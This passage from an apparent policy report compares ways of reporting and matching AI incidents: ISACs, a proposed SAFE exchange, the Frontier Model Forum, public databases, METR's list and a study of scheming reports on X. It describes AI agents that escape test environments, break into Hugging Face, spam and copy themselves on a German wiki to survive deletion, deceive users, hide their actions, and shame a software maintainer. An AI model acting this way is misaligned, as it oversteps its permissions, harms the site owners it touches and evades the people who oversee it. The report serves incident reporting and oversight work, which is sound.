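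According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters, the Super Intelligence Force discussed on 12 November how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Banks and power companies already have ISACs, so the government could ask for those reports through them without building anything new. But "AI-powered attack" describes the work of criminals and spies, and a bank that found an agent moving through its test servers might not call it an attack.

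### The case for using the existing centres

Within months of the Action Plan, the IT-ISAC argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the country did not need another centre. It called AI "just one of many tools in an attacker's arsenal" and pointed out that nobody has proposed an ISAC for phishing or custom malware, which attackers also use. It argued that a company needs a centre that looks at all dangers together so that it can decide which to deal with first.

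The IT-ISAC also argues that nothing prevents the government from sharing any information it has about AI threats today. The existing centres have procedures for sending and receiving sensitive reports, and they exchange information with one another through the National Council of ISACs. The IT-ISAC's members already discuss AI threats in its technical committee and special interest groups. Sector centres also know how the same threat affects a hospital and a power station differently.

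The IT-ISAC has an interest in this conclusion, since a new centre could compete with it for members and attention, but that doesn't make the conclusion wrong. Andersen accepted much of the argument in February when he said the government did not want to duplicate what companies already had. The official reply is that AI security affects every sector, so a body that belongs to one sector is poorly placed to collect information about it.

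The IT-ISAC probably has the stronger argument about criminals who use AI. The ARTEX campaigns are attacks, and a bank's ISAC can handle an attack by software as well as one by a person. The argument is much weaker for runaway agents because it assumes there is an attacker. The agents on the German wiki had no attacker behind them, so an analyst trained to ask who is attacking and why would have started with the wrong question. Those affected also had no sector in common. They included a chemistry teacher, two Polish tech workers and a university, and it is hard to think of an existing ISAC they could all have joined.

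The National Council could in principle connect reports across sectors. Anderson, who also chairs the council, said it was considering a working group on AI for all the centres. But the group would focus on how ISACs can use AI responsibly in their own work, not on how to recognise other people's agents.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the only one of these arrangements designed around agents that misbehave. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in late July 2026, less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. On 4 August the alliance, which by then had more than 120 member organisations, published draft rules for public comment. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists among the contributors Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face, which might have learned sooner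 whose agents were on its servers if the exchange had already existed.

Under the draft, as Axios summarises it, members would have to report three kinds of event:

- An AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system goes on probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

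Members would also report certain near misses. The third kind of event is unusual because the duty to report it arises from what the operator did after becoming suspicious. An operator that stopped its agents at once would have less to report than one that let them run to see what happened.

"Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," according to the draft. A company would have to report an event even if its agent believed it was in a simulation, although that belief might explain the event. The US agencies' definition of a "control incident", by contrast, excludes anything an operator or attacker told the agent to do. If an agent broke into an airline's server after reading a hidden command on a web page, the event would count under SAFE's definition but not the agencies'. SAFE's rule is better for a clearinghouse because members can report an event before working out why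 the agent did it.

The rule does not settle what "without authorisation" means. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists Amazon and Perplexity as alliance members, and the two companies have been in court over whether Perplexity's shopping agent may use Amazon's website. If both took part in SAFE, Amazon might expect a report every time the agent logged in, while Perplexity might think no report was needed.

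Members would have to keep the prompts, the agent's record of its steps, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. The draft's deadlines, which Cybersecurity Dive and Axios describe, are these:

| Step | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | As soon as possible | The affected organisation |
| Notice of a credible data exposure | 72 hours | The member's customers |
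| Initial report, in confidence | Four business days | SAFE |
| Preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days | The public |
| Update on repairs | 90 days | Not specified in either account |

The four-day limit is much shorter than California's 15 days. The 30-day limit is less strict than it looks, because a company may hold back its public report for security, legal or investigative reasons, and one facing a lawsuit will nearly always have a legal reason.

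SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. They would review the model, its safeguards and tools, the monitoring, the people in charge and the suppliers. The Linux Foundation says SAFE could also publish reusable tests and detection rules, which might let a small web host catch the kind of behaviour that a large company had already seen. This work is useful, but it differs from working out which sightings involve the same agents. Five reports of agents escaping through a download server would be enough to recommend a better-protected server, even if nobody established whether any two involved the same swarm.

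Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". They could presumably learn from the exchange without deciding what it published, which should reassure companies that want to limit regulators' involvement. Those companies would be more reassured if the observers could not act on what they saw.

### Flight recorders and lawsuits

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that an agent's harness, or scaffolding, is like an aircraft's flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does. SAFE's other model, NASA's reporting system, is a separate part of aviation safety. Its analysts work mainly from what pilots write and say, while flight recorders matter most to accident investigators.

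SAFE would ask companies to report as frankly as pilots do and to hand over the kind of evidence a crash investigation collects, but without the protection that makes pilots frank. Under the draft, regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights". A critical newsletter item, TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, points out that a victim's lawyer can therefore demand the records a company keeps so that others can learn. TinyFish also notes that the draft has no independent body like NASA to hold the data. The 2015 information-sharing law would probably protect only part of these records.

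There is a reasonable case for leaving the victims' rights alone. A private alliance has no power to cancel them, and a hospital should not lose its claim over patient records copied by an agent because the agent's operator filed a report. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share, but he said this in the proposal's first days, before any company had to send a report that could cost it money.

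### Who has joined, and whether SAFE has begun

SAFE is still a proposal. When the alliance moved under the Linux Foundation on 2 September, its website, Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments. SAFE has apparently not begun taking reports since, so nobody has had to meet its deadlines and it has never matched two sightings.

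The alliance includes Microsoft, Nvidia and the French developer Mistral, and Amazon joined on the day the draft came out. But The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were still outside in September, and *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) reports that Google was also absent at the launch. Those three companies' models were involved in most of the known incidents of 2026, so an exchange without them would hear about many events only from the victims.

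Part of the reason is a dispute over open models, which the alliance promotes and which anyone can download, inspect and change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company stayed out because he feared that people would turn such models into weapons, and he called for compulsory safety testing of all models. The Linux Foundation promises that no single vendor or part of the industry will control SAFE's findings. Even so, SAFE might have to report that downloadable models are especially hard to trace because their developers have no logs. Outsiders would watch closely how an alliance founded to promote those models handled such a finding. Moving SAFE into a separate organisation might be the simplest way to bring in companies that agree with the alliance only about incidents.

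### The German wiki under SAFE's rules

If SAFE had been running in May 2026 with OpenAI as a member, whether the posts by OpenAI's agents on DseWiki were reportable would have depended on whose authorisation counts. OpenAI had apparently not authorised the agents to write. But anyone could edit the wiki, so a lawyer could argue that its owner had authorised everyone. That argument gets weaker after 2 June, when the moderator began deleting the posts, and weaker still once the agents made backup copies to survive the deletions.

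Suppose SAFE's analysts accepted that the agents had no authorisation, and that every deadline ran from the day OpenAI recognised what was happening. Here is how the case would have gone:

| Date | Event | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | An agent posts successfully for the first time | None, unless someone at OpenAI noticed |
| 2 June | The moderator finds the posts and deletes them as spam | None, because the wiki is not a member |
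| 16–22 June | The agents make about 13,000 edits, nearly all from Microsoft's cloud | Probably none from Microsoft, which had little reason to look |
| 26 June | Internet addresses related to OpenAI visit the wiki | If the visitors understood what they saw, a warning to the wiki at once and a confidential report from OpenAI by 2 July |
| Start of July | The agents post again | Possibly a further ground for reporting, if OpenAI already suspected them |
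| 26 July | | OpenAI's preliminary public report, unless it had grounds to delay |
| 4 September | Researchers publish the posts | If OpenAI had truly not known before, its confidential report by 11 September |
| 24 September | | OpenAI's update on repairs, counting from 26 June |

OpenAI, as the operator, would therefore have had to file the first report, which would have been due no earlier than the end of June. If OpenAI had met the 30-day deadline, the public would have learned of the wiki about forty days sooner than it did, and the moderator would have known within days what the "spam" was. SAFE's analysts could also have already had the report when the Hugging Face break-in became public on 16 July, and could have asked whether the agents there were OpenAI's too.

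That account counts the deadlines from 26 June, but a staff member who glances at a page does not necessarily understand it. If OpenAI officials learned of the wiki only some weeks before September, as Reuters's sources suggested, the deadlines might have started in July or August. SAFE would have had to take OpenAI's word for the date, and a company that wanted more time could delay the deadlines by taking longer to decide what it had seen.

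Microsoft is the only company in the case that joined the alliance, and the draft invites cloud providers to take part. But Microsoft probably wouldn't have noticed the activity itself, because thousands of visits to an old wiki are very little traffic for a large cloud, and the customer was a well-known company. It would have been more useful for answering questions. If someone had sent SAFE the wiki's server log, Microsoft could have told the analysts whether the addresses belonged to one customer, provided its contracts allowed it.

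### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The developers missing from the alliance already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit where the largest AI developers work together on the safety of their most powerful models. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information.

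The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security. Threats include attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm. A developer that discovered a new way to get around safeguards could warn the other five before attackers tried it on them.

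These subjects only partly cover an agent that gets loose. The wiki agents were not a flaw in the usual sense, and nobody was manipulating them. They discovered that they could write to old websites just by requesting a page, which might count as a capability of concern, but few people in June would have called it a danger to society. OpenAI's engineers could easily have decided that the agreement did not apply. It would have applied more clearly to the break-in at Hugging Face.

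The Forum's announcement explained the subjects but did not include the text of the agreement or any case that members had shared, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether members are required to share a given event or merely allowed to. Some secrecy is sensible because a published list of flaws would help attackers, and competition law also gives rivals reason to be careful about what they tell one another. But a warning shared only among six developers would not have reached Hugging Face, which was not one of them, or the owner of a wiki.

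Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the Forum and the alliance, so in principle they could notice when a report to one described the same agents as a report to the other. But confidentiality rules would probably prevent them from telling anyone. A formal link between the two organisations would work better. It could let their analysts compare digital fingerprints of phrases and keys without exchanging the reports.

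### Members and bystanders

Of the three, SAFE's proposed mandate fits agents best. It rests on an agreement among members, so SAFE could accept an event that broke no law and had no attacker, as long as the agent had gone somewhere without permission. It could not compel a company that stayed out. The AI-ISAC's mandate comes from a policy document and covers threats to critical infrastructure, which would not include an incident at the gardening forum. The Forum's agreement binds the companies that know most about their own agents, but its purpose only partly overlaps with collecting sightings.

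Companies have most reason to trust the Forum, because all its members have similar secrets to protect. Trust in the AI-ISAC will depend on legal protection, which the government's new council for infrastructure companies doesn't give its members. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the centre's chief security officer, Errol Weiss, says the government has to deal with the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents. Members of an AI-ISAC with the same gap would probably share plenty about attackers but little about their own mistakes.

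On technical capacity, SAFE's list of evidence includes almost everything an analyst would want, but the draft only obliges members to preserve that evidence, not to hand it over. The Forum's members have the logs and people who can read them, but they lack the traces that agents leave on other people's websites, which are the other half of the evidence in most cases.

None of the three has an obvious place for a stranger to send those traces. SAFE comes closest, since the draft invites independent researchers to take part and requires members to warn the organisations their agents have affected, whether or not they belong to the exchange. A volunteer group such as the Swarmchasers might still hesitate to join. If its members read a confidential report and then found the same phrase on a public website, they would have to ask whether they could still publish their own discovery.

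The retired teacher is not a researcher and has no reason to join an exchange. She could ask her web host to pass on the four hundred posts, and a host that belonged to SAFE might do so, but only as a favour. The duties in the draft fall mainly on companies whose agents have done something wrong, and the posts did not come from the host's own agent.

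## Public AI incident databases

The retired teacher can search a public database for other sightings like hers without anyone's permission. Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents and publish at least some of what they know. Most rely on news articles and other published accounts, so an event usually has to become public before they list it.

### How the main collections work

A small nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the AI Incident Database. Each entry covers one incident and links to published reports about it. Anyone may submit a report, and the site encourages people to submit even if they aren't sure the event qualifies. Two editors handle the submissions. One of them, Daniel Atherton, has also contributed 902 new incidents, far more than anyone else. Anonymous contributors account for 156.

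The database had 1,140 incidents in August 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. By late November 2026, its entry numbers had reached 1846. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 109 new entries from February to April, about 36 a month. The numbering implies more than 50 a month since then.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is more than ten times as large and mostly automatic. It takes news articles from Event Registry, and an AI model summarizes and labels each event. An "incident" has caused harm, while a "hazard" plausibly could. In early December 2026 the monitor held about 19,565 incidents and hazards. It is still a beta version, and the OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views.

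Many of the hazards are not events. Six of the nine entries for 2 December were hazards, including Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction and the Greek prime minister's warning to students about deepfakes. The OECD also lists a group of academic studies as a hazard, under the title *Studies Warn of Security and Transparency Risks in AI Agents*. Anyone counting sightings of agents would first have to remove such entries.

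MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, launched a more private scheme with more than 15 companies in October 2024 (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can report an attack on an AI system or an accident involving one. Only a group of trusted contributors sees the anonymised reports. Organisations that submit a report may be invited to join the group, which gives companies a reason to report. The records build on STIX, the standard format for cyber threat information, and MITRE (2024) compares the scheme to CVE, its catalogue of software flaws. MITRE (2025) later made faster incident sharing one of its goals for the year.

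Some newer registers cover only agents. One is the *Agent Incident Registry*, which the AI security company Enkrypt AI runs and calls "CVE for agent incidents". Every record needs a permanent number, at least one source that the company has retrieved, and a sentence quoted from that source. The registry separates events that harmed someone from researchers' demonstrations. It also has a class for safety failures that no adversary triggered, which is close to the US agencies' idea of a control incident.

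| Collection | Source of entries | Who checks them | Size | Can a stranger submit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Published reports | Two editors | Entry numbers up to 1846 in late November 2026 | Yes |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Mostly software | About 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 | Apparently not |
| MITRE's scheme | Confidential reports | Not clear from its announcements | Not public | Yes, but only trusted contributors see the reports |
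| Enkrypt AI's registry | Public sources, including news, court filings and other databases | Automatic rules, then a curator | No total on its main pages | Yes, with a link to a source |

### METR's list of agent incidents

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, keeps a much shorter list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an agent took steps that clearly went against its user's intention. METR rates each case on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a closed test environment. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions, including lying to users and choosing the approach least likely to be caught (METR, 2026).

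Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier the agent stays within the bounds of its task, and in the highest it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 does the finer grading within each tier, although seven of the cases involve Opus 4.7 itself.

METR found both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 cases (57%). In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, an agent that did erase the evidence would probably be missing from the list, which makes this conclusion less reassuring.

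The list also depends on who was willing to publish. METR took 18 cases from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its new models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may misbehave more often than OpenAI's, or Anthropic may just publish more about its models' misbehavior. Enkrypt AI warns that the counts in its own registry "track who publishes, not who gets attacked."

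METR says it adds cases as it finds them. But the count was still 44 in August, when METR called on companies to track such incidents systematically, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports.

### The 698 incidents found on X

Few people who see an agent misbehave talk to a journalist, but some post a screenshot. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs used such posts to look for incidents the databases had missed. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, and a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute paid for the study. They define "scheming" as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developer or user did not intend, but they also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

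They searched the social network X for posts that met three conditions. A post had to mention AI. It had to contain either a word related to scheming or an expression of shock or fear. It also had to include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. They then narrowed the results in steps:

1. The search found 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.
2. A cheap language model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
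3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that a mundane explanation was less plausible than one related to scheming, and 895 posts scored at least that.
4. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

Only 30 of the 698 scored 7 or more. The highest score, an 8, went to an agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming him.

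To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. They agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus agreed with their consensus at 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Opus was therefore about as consistent with the experts as they were with each other, though 52 posts is a small sample.

The study found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise within five months. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI in general does not fully explain the rise in incidents.

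That still doesn't show that agents were misbehaving five times as often. If 1,000 such events happened every month, and the share that people posted with convincing evidence rose from 6.5% to 31.9%, the count would rise from 65 to 319 with no increase in events. The cut-off score makes the count especially sensitive to changes in how people post. Of the incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so if users got a little better at including evidence, many posts that would once have scored 4 would count as incidents.

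Events may also have increased because more people were using agents. Several new models and OpenClaw, a freely available agent program, came out during the study. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations. To calculate how often agents misbehave, they would need to know how many times agents ran without trouble, which only the companies might know.

Most of the posts seem to have come from people describing their own agents or chatbots, so the study mainly collected reports from operators and users rather than from bystanders like the teacher. It still found many incidents that the press had ignored, and the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of them.

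### Testing the databases on two cases

The German wiki and urlquery.net cases show whether a database can reveal a pattern before the press reports it. Researchers published the wiki posts on 4 September and the urlquery.net findings on 23 September.

| Collection | German wiki | urlquery.net |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | One entry, from Reuters, TechCrunch and OpenAI, made no earlier than 4 September | Apparently no entry naming the site |
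| OECD monitor | Two entries dated 4 September and one dated 6 September, from news articles | Apparently no entry naming the site |
| MITRE's scheme | Outsiders cannot check | Outsiders cannot check |
| Enkrypt AI's registry | Unclear; its 4 September version came out the same day as the findings | Not in the 4 September version, which came too early |
| METR's list | Not among the 44 cases | Not among the 44 cases |

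The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* gives 24 May as the date of the wiki incident but does not show when the editors created the entry. They cannot have created it from these sources before Reuters published its story on 4 September, 94 days after the wiki's moderator noticed the posts on 2 June.

The moderator would have had trouble getting the posts into the database in June, because a new incident normally needs a report published somewhere else. The exception is a "variant", an event with the same causes, harms and AI system as one already listed. But the posts could not have been listed as variants of the Hugging Face attack, the most obvious incident to compare them with, because it had not happened yet.

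Kovacs (2026) reported the urlquery.net findings in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* the day after they came out, so a lack of press coverage doesn't explain why urlquery.net is missing from the AI Incident Database. The database does include some of the activity under other names. For example, it has an entry for the Tencent-linked agents, which investigators discovered through urlquery.net.

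It also connects the US Education Department's civil rights office with its information security incidents. This may refer to a failed break-in that Cable, Chiu and colleagues found using records from urlquery.net and a Portuguese web archive (*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, 2026). But someone who noticed odd scans on urlquery.net and searched the database for the site's name would probably find nothing.

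The database's entry numbers show how closely it follows publicity. Cable and colleagues put three campaigns on one timeline: an attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, from 5 May to 18 June; the wiki activity from 24 May to 22 June; and the Hugging Face attack from 9 to 13 July. Researchers have linked all three to OpenAI's agents. The campaigns are numbered 1797, 1668 and 1604 respectively in the AI Incident Database. If the editors number entries in the order they add them, as they seem to, the campaigns entered the database in the reverse of the order in which they began.

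AI Incident Database's *Information security* reports that RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 packages. The damage was obvious, but the event counted as an AI incident only once researchers linked it to agents, and RubyGems could not confirm that an AI had written the packages. The database dates the incident to 11 May, the same day that, according to Willison, agents were posting test links on a wiki. A clearinghouse that received reports from both sites that month might have had an early hint of what followed.

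Sean McGregor, the database's executive director, would like it to provide more information about the present. His slides for NIST's May workshop, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), propose "nowcasting", which means estimating what is happening now from recent, incomplete data. Statistics could correct for a predictable delay between an event and its entry in the database. They would help much less with the wiki, where nobody yet knew there was anything to report.

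On this evidence, a collection that depends on the press cannot show a pattern before the press does. Shaffer Shane and colleagues came closer to showing one early by using users' posts directly. Their data showed a rise by March, four months before the Hugging Face attack became public. But the incidents were mostly small, and they would not have led anyone to an old German wiki.

Transluce also publishes reports without waiting for press coverage. On 14 October it published a volunteer's report that agents built on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models had tried to get past website restrictions while taking public tests of their abilities. The volunteer had not established that any of the attempts worked. A register like this can be ahead of the press only because people actively look for traces.

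### What openness gives and what it costs

Giving each record a permanent number lets everyone refer to the same event. Enkrypt AI never reuses a number, and if it renames a record, the old link still works. Two volunteers who think they have found traces of the RubyGems campaign can both cite record 1797, even if they describe the campaign differently.

Open data also lets people do work that the original collectors didn't plan. Anyone can download the whole AI Incident Database. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that uses a language model to sort the database's reports by type of risk and severity of harm. Enkrypt AI also offers exports, but it reserves all rights until it issues an open licence, so people have to ask before reusing its data.

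The main drawback of public incident databases is that they lack the most useful evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that existing reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning or browser history.

Relying on the news also favours events that make a good story. An agent that deletes a company's files may get an article, while one that leaves four hundred dull posts on a forum probably won't. Using several databases doesn't help much, because they often start from the same articles. If the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both list an event, they may just have used the same Reuters story. The overlap between them would therefore be a poor basis for estimating how many incidents both had missed.

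One event can also generate many news reports. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* lists a single entry for the Hugging Face attack, with 12 reports attached. The OECD monitor has at least four entries on the attack, including the one that also covers the German wiki. The earliest of the four, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dates from 28 July and describes two models breaching five platforms.

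OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) appeared three days later. Its summary describes breaches at Hugging Face and, wrongly, at Modal, but says that no agents left OpenAI's network. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), which followed on 6 August, describes agents that had coordinated for months. A reader who didn't know the case could easily count three separate escapes.

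Avoiding this takes editors, which costs money. The AI Incident Database asks visitors for donations, and in January 2026 McGregor began a series of posts on its blog with one about the database's funding. The database has two editors, one of whom does most of the work, so a single resignation could leave a long backlog.

### Whether a database could take the teacher's report

Public databases can accept reports of odd, harmless behaviour more easily than the police or a regulator can, because they set their own criteria, but a report usually still needs a source. The teacher could send Enkrypt AI a link to her own forum, and a curator could retrieve and quote the posts. But it would be hard to verify that an AI agent wrote them, and Enkrypt AI sets unverifiable leads aside without counting them. The AI Incident Database might accept her posts as a variant of the German wiki incident if she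 could show that the same system was behind both, but none of the databases can make an operator confirm this.

Companies have little reason to report their own failures to a site that publishes them. MITRE's scheme addresses this by keeping reports confidential, but this stops volunteers from searching them. The two cases that companies gave METR anonymously suggest that companies will share a little with an organization they already work with. Publication may appeal to a bystander with nothing to hide, because she can at least see that someone used her report.

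The databases are weakest at matching related incidents. On the page for the German wiki, an editor has linked a related incident in which agents used Vanderbilt University's link shortener, but the press had already connected the two. The page's automatic list of incidents with similar text includes a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, Uber cars that ran red lights, and Wikipedia bots that got stuck in a loop. The entry even lists the wiki itself as one of the AI systems involved.

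## Why no body combines the reports, and whether one should

Several jurisdictions already had rules on reporting AI incidents in 2026, but the public mostly learned of that year's incidents in other ways. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, lists the sources as independent researchers, AI companies, companies that agents had breached, and government testers. At least five obstacles could explain why nobody combined what these groups knew. One way to test each explanation is to imagine removing only that obstacle and ask whether anyone would have combined the sightings sooner.

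### Five explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation is that no law or agreement gives any body the task. If one had been given the task by May, it could have searched public websites for odd posts, as Von Arx and Byrd did in late August, and might have found the German wiki while agents were still using it. Only waiting for reports would have helped much less, because the wiki's moderator thought the posts were spam.

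Combining reports would also have made little difference at Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue for better information-sharing requirements and note that OpenAI announced its agents' role five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. But OpenAI's staff had connected the agents to the breach only the day before the announcement, so they had no finding to share for most of those five days.

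California does not fit this explanation well, because the state has told an office to take reports from developers and the public. According to GovAI, officials there said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for compulsory reporting. Volunteers matched many of the traces, though nobody had assigned them the task.

Another explanation is that definitions of an incident differ, so one event is split among several agencies. For example, the Hugging Face attack was a cybersecurity incident for the victim and a control incident for the operator. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

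A single broad definition would have helped most with the wiki. OpenAI officials apparently knew about it some weeks before 4 September, and a duty to report harmless but uninstructed activity could have brought the case to an agency in August. But analysts match reports by the traces they contain, so a strange page title that appears in two reports is the same clue whether the offices holding them call the event spam, a crime or a control incident. Narrow definitions therefore explain why some reports never reached an agency, but not why agencies would fail to compare the reports they had.

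A third possibility is that developers scattered the evidence by reporting privately to whichever office they chose. OpenAI, for example, told the EU's AI Office about Hugging Face and the Australian government about the Medicare breach. If OpenAI had been required to report everything to one office, that office would have known about Hugging Face in July, and probably about the wiki and the Medicare breach by late August. It could then have asked, about a month before outsiders could, whether the three events had a common cause.

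But OpenAI already had its own records of all three events, so it did not need an outside office to compare them. A single office would also not have learned about incidents that developers had missed.

Observers may also fail to recognise agents, or not know whom to tell. If the wiki's moderator had recognised the agents on 2 June and told someone willing to publish their posts, investigators could have started about three months earlier. They would probably have made quick progress, since volunteers found more sites within hours of the publication in September. Of the five changes, getting observers to recognise and report agents would probably have done most to join the sightings on wikis and similar sites. Guidance for developers does little to help observers do this, and Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that such guidance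 leaves victims dangerously exposed. Recognising an agent is only a first step, though, since Hugging Face knew that agents had broken in but could not tell whose they were.

Finally, companies have reasons to keep quiet. A candid report can help someone sue them, bad publicity can drive customers away, competition law makes rivals wary of sharing information, and a cloud host's contracts may stop it from saying who rented a machine. Without these worries, OpenAI might have contacted the wiki's moderator in August, and Microsoft might have confirmed whose agents were using its cloud. But removing them would have changed little in May and June, when hardly anyone knew there was anything to report. Companies also sometimes disclose embarrassing events despite these worries, as Anthropic did with the visa applications. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database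 Gains Support* (2025) quotes Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. She argues that a well-designed reporting system lowers the risk from lawsuits, because taking part gives a company evidence that it acted reasonably.

### The argument for one central body

Since each obstacle accounts for only part of the delay, it is tempting to create one body that could deal with most of them. The argument for doing so has three premises:

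1. A fragment says little on its own.
2. Matching fragments requires shared data.
3. Someone has to hold that data.

Hoefer points out that people can dismiss one strange event as an edge case, while a collection of them starts to reveal patterns. This is true of the retired teacher's four hundred forum posts, but less true of a large find like the German wiki, which alone gave researchers enough evidence to identify OpenAI. The argument for combining reports is therefore strongest for the small sightings that existing bodies are most likely to ignore.

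Offices can match more reports of the same event if they share them. Suppose ten people see the same swarm and report it to five offices, with two reports going to each. Ten reports make 45 possible pairs, but only five of those pairs are in the same office, so analysts who look only at their own files can find at most 11% of the matches. With two offices and five reports in each, they could find 20 matches, or 44%, while a single office with all ten reports could find all 45.

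But offices can compare reports without pooling them, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did with the stolen credentials. Each office could keep its own reports and share only an index. That makes the third premise the weakest, at least if it means one body must hold all the reports.

A better reason for a central body may be that someone would be responsible for following up reports. The teacher would know where to send hers, and if nobody acted on it, it would be clear who had failed.

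### Objections to a central body

A central store would contain victims' logs, working access keys and accounts of companies' weaknesses, and a thief could steal them all in one break-in. In January 2024 intruders got into a system at CISA, the US government's own cybersecurity agency, that held security information about chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had copied any of it.

A central body could also keep a pattern secret. At a parliamentary hearing, the British MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If one body held every report, similar redactions could keep the evidence from the volunteers who did much of the matching in 2026.

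Foreign partners might not trust an office in Washington either. It would need victims abroad to send it their server logs, and it would probably have needed Tencent's help to attribute the fleet on Tencent's cloud. An international body might get this cooperation more easily, but governments would first have to agree on its staff, funding and powers.

Even a national body could take years to set up. Congress passed CIRCIA four years ago, but the compulsory reporting it requires has still not begun, and the planned AI-ISAC has apparently not opened either. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reports that at a House hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison asked how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to develop while the technology changed. These delays are a good reason to start with something small, such as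 a shared inbox, while legislators debate the rest.

Some security experts doubt that the problem needs a new institution. In CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne and several others argue that established security principles can largely control the threat. Matt Hartman, formerly of CISA, recommends monitoring agents, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the December hearing that the incidents trace back to human decisions. People designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and started the runs, and the law can require them to take reasonable care.

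Better containment would probably have prevented many of the sightings, as these experts argue. But someone still has to check whether the containment works, and reports from outsiders are one of the few ways to do that without relying on the operator's word.

Containment also depends on a competent operator. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, says Anthropic's most capable models could not copy themselves and run in the wild, because they need machines that are effectively supercomputers. This limit doesn't apply to smaller models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, in which freely available models running on local machines powered a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. The worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. If someone released such a program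 and left it unattended, no AI company would have logs of what it did.

### How CVE links many organisations

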